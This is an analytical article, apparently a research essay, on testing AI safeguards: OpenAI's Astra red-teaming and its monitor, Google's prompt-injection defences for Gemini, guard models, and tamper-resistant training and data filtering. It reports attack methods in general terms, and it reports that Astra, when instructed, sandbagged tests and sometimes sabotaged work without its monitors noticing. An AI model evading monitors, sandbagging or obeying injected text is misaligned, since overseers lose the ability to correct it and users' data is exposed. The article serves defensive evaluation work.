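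OpenAI also hired four private red-teaming firms. They had grey-box access through a testing interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required it to unlock forbidden behaviour without making the model much less capable. OpenAI doesn't name the firms or say how many hours they worked, so it is hard to estimate how likely they were to find an existing weakness. The company's own staff had better access and did find new jailbreaks. The extra access might have helped, or the staff might have already found and fixed the easier jailbreaks. The staff's discoveries might also not have met the criteria set for the firms.

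SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, tested the biological safeguards separately. The safeguards blocked 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought they should, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests they blocked also rose, from 1 to 4.7 per cent. OpenAI's own tests of the model's biology refusals show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with unnecessary refusals rising from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better than its predecessor both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. That may well be true overall, but in biology the stronger safeguards also blocked more harmless requests.

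### A monitor for the model's own misbehaviour

Astra also has a monitor for cases where nobody has asked for anything harmful. While the model uses tools, the monitor checks its reasoning and actions for signs that it is going beyond its instructions, for example by deleting files that the user wanted to keep. The monitor can pause or end the task if it finds something serious, but it runs alongside the work, so the model may do some damage first. Some requests to OpenAI's API also carry no lasting identifier for the conversation, so the monitor can't link them together or pause the work.

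In this threat model the attacker is the model itself, so a test goes out of date whenever the model changes. OpenAI measured how well its models could follow instructions about the form or content of their own reasoning. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 16.1 per cent of cases and Astra in 60.9 per cent. A model that controls its reasoning better could also hide more from a monitor that reads it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being noticed, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI adds that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor when nobody tells it to. Still, a monitor that worked well on the old model may work less well on the new one, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

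OpenAI's published account of its safeguards is a summary of an internal report and omits details that might help attackers. For example, the company developed three detailed biological scenarios for testing and showed them only to selected outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) groups the company's protections by stage, from sandboxes during research to misuse safeguards after release.

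The testing was useful because it found jailbreaks that OpenAI could act on, but it required a lot of computing and caused several weeks of delay. OpenAI told customers to expect more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, including interruptions to long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Google's test of Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports Google's most informative published test, which covers prompt injections that reach an agent through emails or documents. The attacker can put text where Gemini will find it, but doesn't control the user's request or know in advance the private information they want. The attack succeeds if Gemini makes a specific tool call, such as sending an email, that contains that information. A program can check this exactly, so the test needs no judge to decide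 whether an answer is harmful enough.

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind first tested eight add-on defences on Gemini 2.0. For each defence, they compared attacks prepared against an undefended model with adaptive attacks, which were prepared against the defended one. The adaptive attack did as well or better in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight it did worse, and the researchers suspect that those defences gave the attack's search a misleading signal without being any stronger. Gradient masking has the same effect in image classifiers. A tester who had run only the adaptive attacks would have overestimated some of these defences, so it is worth running both kinds.

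Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. The training included attacks that misused an email tool, but the researchers left out a calendar tool to test whether the training would generalise to it. The table gives the success rates of three automated attack methods for stealing a passport number, with add-on defences switched off.

| Tool and attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
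|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the average attack success rate was about 47 per cent lower against Gemini 2.5 than against Gemini 2.0, by which they mean percentage points, as their table gives a drop from 89 to 42 per cent. But an attacker who picks the best method for each tool succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time on average against Gemini 2.0 and 74.1 per cent against Gemini 2.5, a reduction of 26 points. For the calendar tool, which was missing from the training, the best attack's success rate hardly fell.

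Google tested both models on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say that without the adaptive tests they would have overestimated the new model's robustness.

The training was more effective when combined with another defence, a warning placed after the retrieved text not to reveal private information. Against the strongest attack on the calendar tool, the warning alone reduced the attack's success rate to 10.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0. On Gemini 2.5, which also had the training, the rate with the warning was 6.2 per cent. The warning could, however, stop the agent from sharing private information when the user wants it to, such as giving a passport number to a travel agent.

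Publishing these results gave attackers rather little help. They learn that calendar tools were a weak point in early 2025, but attacks that cost less than $10 to prepare already worked against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. The main burden of the testing was computing power, so the researchers tested the add-on defences in only one scenario. The results also cover only the model itself, and the further protections in Google's products might stop attacks that work against the model alone.

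The Gemini results also call for caution about a more recent figure from OpenAI. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected injection attacks against Astra and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from competitions in early 2026, before Astra's release, so like Google's 1,799 prompts, they were not designed for the model being tested.

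Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the indirect injection attempts made by OpenAI's own automated attacker, compared with 96.23 per cent for the older model. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 19 per cent of the time against Astra and 98 per cent of the time against the older model. With 1,000 attempts, the figure for Astra would be 88 per cent. This is a big improvement for a user whose agent occasionally reads a malicious email, but much less reassuring if an attacker can send thousands.

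### How the three compare

The verdicts below apply to the people who carried out the published tests. For Anthropic, these were mainly bounty participants and government institutes. For OpenAI, they were the outside firms, and for Google, they were its own researchers. The last row covers only outsiders.

| Requirement | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's misuse safeguards on GPT-6 Astra | Google's injection training for Gemini 2.5 |
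|---|---|---|---|
| Date of evidence | February 2025 to January 2026 | September 2026 | May 2025 |
| Precise claim and threat model | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Testers know how it works | Met | Partly met | Met |
| Repeatable behaviour and a usable signal | Partly met | Partly met | Met |
| Parts that testers can separate and switch off | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Outside access and permission to report | Partly met | Access met; permission not disclosed | Not met |

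OpenAI's claim only partly passes because it is hard to refute. The company expects some universal jailbreaks will always exist and wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to find them. A red team that found one in a week wouldn't know whether it had proved OpenAI wrong. The company could fix this by specifying how much time and effort it means, as Clymer and colleagues did for their hypothetical novice.

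Anthropic gets a partial pass for signals because the government institutes saw classifier scores, at least in 2025, while members of the public saw only whether the system had blocked them and the grader's verdict. It gets a partial pass for permission to report because of the bounty's confidentiality terms. OpenAI's testing firms could see which stage had blocked a request, but OpenAI doesn't say whether they could see scores or turn a stage off. OpenAI was also fixing weaknesses during the testing period, so an attack that failed might have worked a few days earlier.

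Google did well on most rows partly because its testers were employees. Its difficulty in testing each safeguard separately is harder to solve, because nobody can switch off adversarial training in a finished model. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 doesn't isolate the effect of the training, since the models also differ in other ways. Shi and colleagues think the newer model's greater ability may have made it easier to attack in some ways, which would hide part of the training's benefit. Testing a copy of Gemini 2.5 made without the training would have isolated the effect, but producing that copy would have been expensive.

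### What outsiders still can't compare

A customer or regulator couldn't tell from these publications whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the stronger biological safeguards, because Anthropic counts hours of human effort and OpenAI counts hours of computing. The companies also define a successful attack differently. Anthropic's red-teamers succeed when they get half the detail an unguarded model would give on most of eight questions. The firms that test OpenAI's safeguards have to show that their method unlocks forbidden behaviour and leaves the model's abilities largely intact.

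The figures for unnecessary refusals are also hard to compare, because they are percentages of different sets of requests. Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.05 per cent of all traffic, and OpenAI's safeguards refused 4.7 per cent of SecureBio's harmless biology requests. If one request in a hundred on an ordinary service were a harmless biology question like SecureBio's, refusing 4.7 per cent of them would amount to 0.047 per cent of traffic. The two developers' safeguards could therefore behave almost identically, or very differently if the share of biology questions were higher or lower.

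GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 overview, covers five practices across the leading developers: training-data filtering, post-training, monitoring, access control, and pre-release evaluations. Of these, monitoring is the easiest to test by comparing results with and without it, because a developer can run the same requests with the monitor on and off. To test data filtering this way, the developer would have to train a second model on the unfiltered data.

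Comparisons work better when one tester applies the same method to several models. For certain kinds of malicious request, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. FAR.AI's leaderboard also uses a common method, but it doesn't include attacks that adapt to the target. OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a shared rating system for jailbreaks. That would make their severity easier to compare, though two companies could still give their testers very different access and time.

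The rate of unnecessary refusals would be the simplest measure to standardise. Anthropic already sets many of its experimental classifiers to refuse 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and other developers could report their own rates on the same collection. WildChat probably contains few advanced biology questions, so developers would also need a shared set of harmless questions on that subject. The attacks would have to run against the same settings that produced the refusal rates, because otherwise a developer could report a low refusal rate from one configuration and a low jailbreak rate from another.

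## Safeguards whose weights are public

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. This gives them white-box access, and nobody can count their queries, charge them for failed attempts or ban them. Some safeguards are released this way. They include guard models, which are language models that companies run to screen another model's requests and answers. Other safeguards are built into the downloadable model, such as training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A company that installs a guard model wants it to work, but the person holding a model with a built-in safeguard may be the attacker, who can alter the model to remove the safeguard.

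### How guard models work

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023. The company using it gives the model a numbered list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023, *Llama Guard*). The model answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the violated categories. In some training examples, Meta removed the violated category from the list and changed the correct answer to "safe", so that the model would learn to judge by the list rather than by a fixed idea of harm. A later version, Llama Guard 4, also reads images, according to NVIDIA.

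Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes a guard that checks one rule at a time and answers Yes or No. Its score compares the probabilities of those two answers. With the settings Google used in its published tests, the score is

$$p=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}.$$

If Yes has a probability of 0.6 and No has 0.2, the score is 0.75. Anyone with the weights can also compute the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, here about 1.1, as a raw score that doesn't saturate.

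OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes any written policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict on whether the content breaks the policy, along with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

| | Llama Guard (2023) | ShieldGemma (2024) | gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | List of categories; Meta supplies six, which users can replace | One rule per query; Google supplies six | Any written policy; OpenAI supplies none |
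| Verdict | Safe or unsafe, with categories | Yes or No | Verdict with reasoning |
| Score | Probability of the first word | Probability of Yes against No | Users can compute one from the weights |
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2, 9 or 27 billion | 20 or 120 billion |
| Training data | Described: 13,997 labelled examples, a quarter of them kept for testing | Described: 10,500 examples, mostly machine-written | Barely described |

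Safeguards with public weights meet most of the requirements for testability without further effort by the developer. The version stays fixed, and testers can read every score and gradient, run the protected model with and without the guard, and start without an invitation. But these safeguards often come without a precise claim to test. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) measures how often the guards label content correctly under several policies at once. The larger guard got every label right for 46.3 per cent of the test items and the smaller one for 43.6 per cent, compared with 52.2 per cent for OpenAI's internal tool. The report's jailbreak tests treat the guards as chatbots, a use that OpenAI advises against, so they don't measure whether an attacker can change a verdict.

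Another OpenAI test measured whether a user's message could make the model disobey instructions from the company running it. The smaller guard resisted in 51.2 per cent of cases, compared with 63.9 per cent for the general model that OpenAI adapted to make it. This is worrying because a guard has to read text written by attackers, although OpenAI didn't run the test on the classification task itself. The company doesn't know why its guards did worse on such tests.

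### What outside tests found

In the broadest independent comparison, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) ran 1,445 prompts through ten guard models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard was the most accurate at 85.3 per cent, and the worst model scored 38 per cent. A guard that blocked nothing would have scored about 35 per cent, the share of prompts that were harmless. The Llama Guard models tested came close to blocking nothing, passing 97 to 99 per cent of the harmless prompts but catching only 4.5 to 21.8 per cent of the harmful ones.

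Young also wrote 145 new prompts, many of which presented harmful requests as business or research. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91 per cent on the published prompts to 33.8 per cent on these. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since about 500 of the 1,300 published prompts were harmless and all but 10 of the new ones were harmful. But if Qwen3Guard passed every harmless prompt, it caught about 85 per cent of the harmful published prompts and only 29 per cent of the harmful new ones, so most of the drop remains when only harmful prompts are counted.

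Young suspects that the guards were trained on the published prompts. That's possible, but the new prompts may just be harder. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, but it was one of two guards that sometimes answered a harmful request instead of classifying it.

The results also depend on which policy testers choose and how they count the guard's verdicts, so two studies of the same guard can disagree without either being wrong. *AprielGuard* (2025) reports using its own policy for gpt-oss-safeguard because OpenAI supplied none, while *CourtGuard* (2026) used one from MLCommons, an industry group. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3Guard adds a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on the context. Testers have to decide whether to count that verdict as a block.

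Young's prompts were also fixed in advance, so none was designed for a particular guard. When Panfilov and colleagues searched for attacks on the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, the attacks they found got past it much more often than existing methods did.

Public weights have also helped researchers find better designs. McKenzie and colleagues used simple, ready-made attacks to get past every existing open-weight guard that they tried. They then made their own guard by prompting Gemma 2, the general model Google had built ShieldGemma from, with instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma overall, and the simple attacks never got past it on a set of clearly dangerous requests. A good prompt had apparently achieved more than Google's specialised training, and nobody could have found this out without access to both models.

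### Rehearsing on a public copy

An attacker can use the same access to practise in private. McKenzie and colleagues prepared one attack on a stand-in system and another using feedback from the target. The first succeeded less than half as often, but it took 15 hours on a high-end graphics chip instead of 507, or $45 instead of about $1,500 at an assumed $3 per hour. The stand-in's filters came from a different company's model, so an attacker who could practise on the target's own filters would probably do better. However, the researchers expect the attack prepared on the stand-in to fail against filters that read an answer while the model is still writing it, as Anthropic's classifiers do.

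A company could download a public guard, fine-tune it on its own data and keep the result private. McKenzie and colleagues recommend either this or starting from a model that was never public, but they tested neither. The closest evidence is from chatbots. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *One Leak Away* that jailbreaks prepared on a public model worked better against private models fine-tuned from it than jailbreaks prepared on unrelated models did. If guards behave the same way, private fine-tuning removes only part of the risk, and a guard built from an unrelated model would be safer.

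*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) finds that attacks on a model's text input can carry over to other models where attacks on its internal representations don't. This is bad for the company because outsiders can only send text to its model.

Measuring the benefit of a private copy would be fairly easy. Suppose a tester finds 100 attacks that beat a public guard. If 60 of them also beat the company's fine-tuned copy and 20 beat a guard built from an unrelated model, fine-tuning has stopped 40 attacks and using an unrelated model would have stopped 80. OpenAI hasn't said how closely gpt-oss-safeguard's weights are related to those of Safety Reasoner, the internal tool whose approach it makes public, so outsiders can't tell whether Safety Reasoner is more like the fine-tuned copy or the unrelated guard.

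Test results from the public guard carry over to a company's private copy for the same reason that attacks do. If outsiders find a weakness in the public guard, the company should assume that its private copy has the same weakness until it has checked.

Publishing guard models seems worthwhile on balance, because many companies couldn't build a guard themselves and would otherwise have none. But a company that is trying to prevent mass-casualty attacks shouldn't rely on a public guard alone. Attackers can practise on their own copy of the guard and then need few queries to the real service, so account monitoring may not catch them either. The company could add a private monitor built from a different model, which attackers couldn't practise on.

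### Safeguards inside the model

Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out any safeguard outside the model. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that this leaves only safeguards in the weights, and that a few steps of fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can remove ordinary refusal training. Researchers have therefore tried to make tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive fine-tuning.

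Qi and colleagues re-examined two early attempts, RepNoise and TAR. The RepNoise paper had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, had reported that the method resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and called it the first to withstand the rigorous red-teaming considered in the paper.

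Qi and colleagues repeated the designers' own attacks five times each, with different random choices. For TAR, they measured the model's score on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The designers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. In the repeats, the most successful run of each attack raised the score above 60 per cent, close to the unprotected model's. For RepNoise, the most successful runs under two of the settings made the model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

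The designers' results fell within the range of the repeats, so the designers had reported honestly, but they had seen only part of that range. The RepNoise code used the training examples in the same order every time, which made the test perfectly repeatable but hid the variation. If an attack works on one run in five, a single run will miss it 80 per cent of the time, and five runs will still miss it 33 per cent of the time. An attacker who holds the weights can keep trying until a run works, and nobody will notice the failures. A tester should fix the random choices when reproducing a result, but has to vary them to find the worst case.

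The first version of TAR also failed without any fine-tuning. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format, its score rose from about 25 to more than 45 per cent, so the model could still answer many of them. TAR's designers independently released a second version that fixed this but had serious side effects. It scored 4.8 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 per cent for the unprotected model, and often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

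Later defences have had similar trouble. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested recent ones against well-known attacks that involve no fine-tuning. Attack success rates rose from below 10 per cent to between 16 and 96 per cent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that people who run a model themselves can often get past its safeguards more easily without changing the weights. A defence may therefore resist fine-tuning as claimed and still give little protection, because attackers will choose whichever method is easiest.

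### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All these methods try to suppress something the model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep the model from learning it. They used a program to search the training data for terms associated with biological threats. In the strictest version, they removed every document with at least two such terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

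The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data, and an otherwise similar model on the unfiltered data. They could therefore compare models trained with and without filtering, which developers of large models usually can't do. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. On the harder of two biology tests, the filtered models did no better than chance.

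O'Brien and colleagues first had to correct the biology tests. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original four-option questions, so a model with no knowledge of biology could appear to have some. They dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. For the harder test, they scored each answer separately so that the model couldn't compare them.

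They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific papers about the filtered subjects. The filtered models resisted for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps at most. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text did not remove this resistance either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, the defence that interrupts a model's internal processing of harmful content.

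Even when filtering keeps a model from learning a fact, the model can still use that fact if an attacker pastes in a document containing it. Circuit breaking helps because it makes the model worse at using such a document.

| Attack | Circuit breaking | Data filtering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on relevant papers | Fails early | Largely holds | Largely holds |
| Supplying a passage that contains the answer | Largely holds | Fails | Largely holds |
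| Fine-tuning and supplying the passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The failure in the second row may matter less than it seems, because an attacker who can find the document can also read it, so the model adds less. But a capable model could still explain the document to a novice or combine it with other documents, and the multiple-choice tests didn't measure either ability.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to attack afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be abusive without any particular knowledge. They also warn that their models were small and not very capable, and that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

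### The attacker's compute and data

The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two graphics chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They think the real obstacle may be getting good training data. The data they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for what a real attacker would need.

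A claim of tamper resistance therefore has to specify both compute and data. Suppose two attackers each have $200 for computing. One has only encyclopedia text, which can undo circuit breaking but has no effect on a filtered model. The other also has thousands of specialist papers and might defeat a filtered model with a slightly larger budget. The claim "resists an attacker with $200" would be true of the filtered model in both cases, but readers couldn't tell from it how close the second attacker came to succeeding. The claim also has to specify whether attackers can supply documents along with their questions, because those who can are able to defeat a filtered model at almost no cost.

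Qi and colleagues compare this with the rating of safes. A TL-15 safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, a modest claim that a buyer can use and a tester can refute. A similar rating would be less reassuring for a model, because a safe's owner can hope that somebody will interrupt the burglar, but nobody interrupts a person working on a downloaded copy. A safe's rating also applies to a particular safe, whereas results for a 6.9-billion-parameter model may not apply to one a hundred times larger. Each step of fine-tuning costs more for a larger model, but the forum post could cite no rigorous study of how the number of steps changes with size.

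### Flaws found after release

When somebody reports a jailbreak of a hosted model, the developer can change the safeguards for every customer at once, but the developer of a downloadable model can only publish a better version. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's warning that nobody can withdraw all the copies of a released model. When TAR's designers corrected their first version, anyone who had already downloaded the original could keep using it.

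This matters less for guard models. A company that learns of a flaw in its guard has good reason to install the new version, though some may be slow to do so. But someone who has a copy of a model with a built-in safeguard may prefer the flawed version. The argument that openness helps defenders depends on somebody fixing the flaws that researchers report, and a published flaw in a built-in safeguard may help attackers for as long as the model remains useful to them.

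Researchers should still publish such flaws, at least in general terms, because other developers may be about to rely on the same defence. But it is most useful to find them before the release. A developer can remove its own safeguards, fine-tune the model as an attacker would, and measure how dangerous the result is. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers of the leading open-weight models were testing this thoroughly. OpenAI has since said that it estimated the worst case for its gpt-oss models, and that this estimate also covers gpt-oss-safeguard, which had no additional training data on biology or cybersecurity.

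If a model isn't very dangerous without its safeguards, their later failure will do limited harm. If the model is very dangerous without them, the safeguards have to withstand everyone who will ever hold a copy, including people who will have cheaper computing and better attacks than today's testers. No published test of a built-in safeguard comes close to showing that it can do this, so the developer of such a model has a strong reason to keep the weights private.
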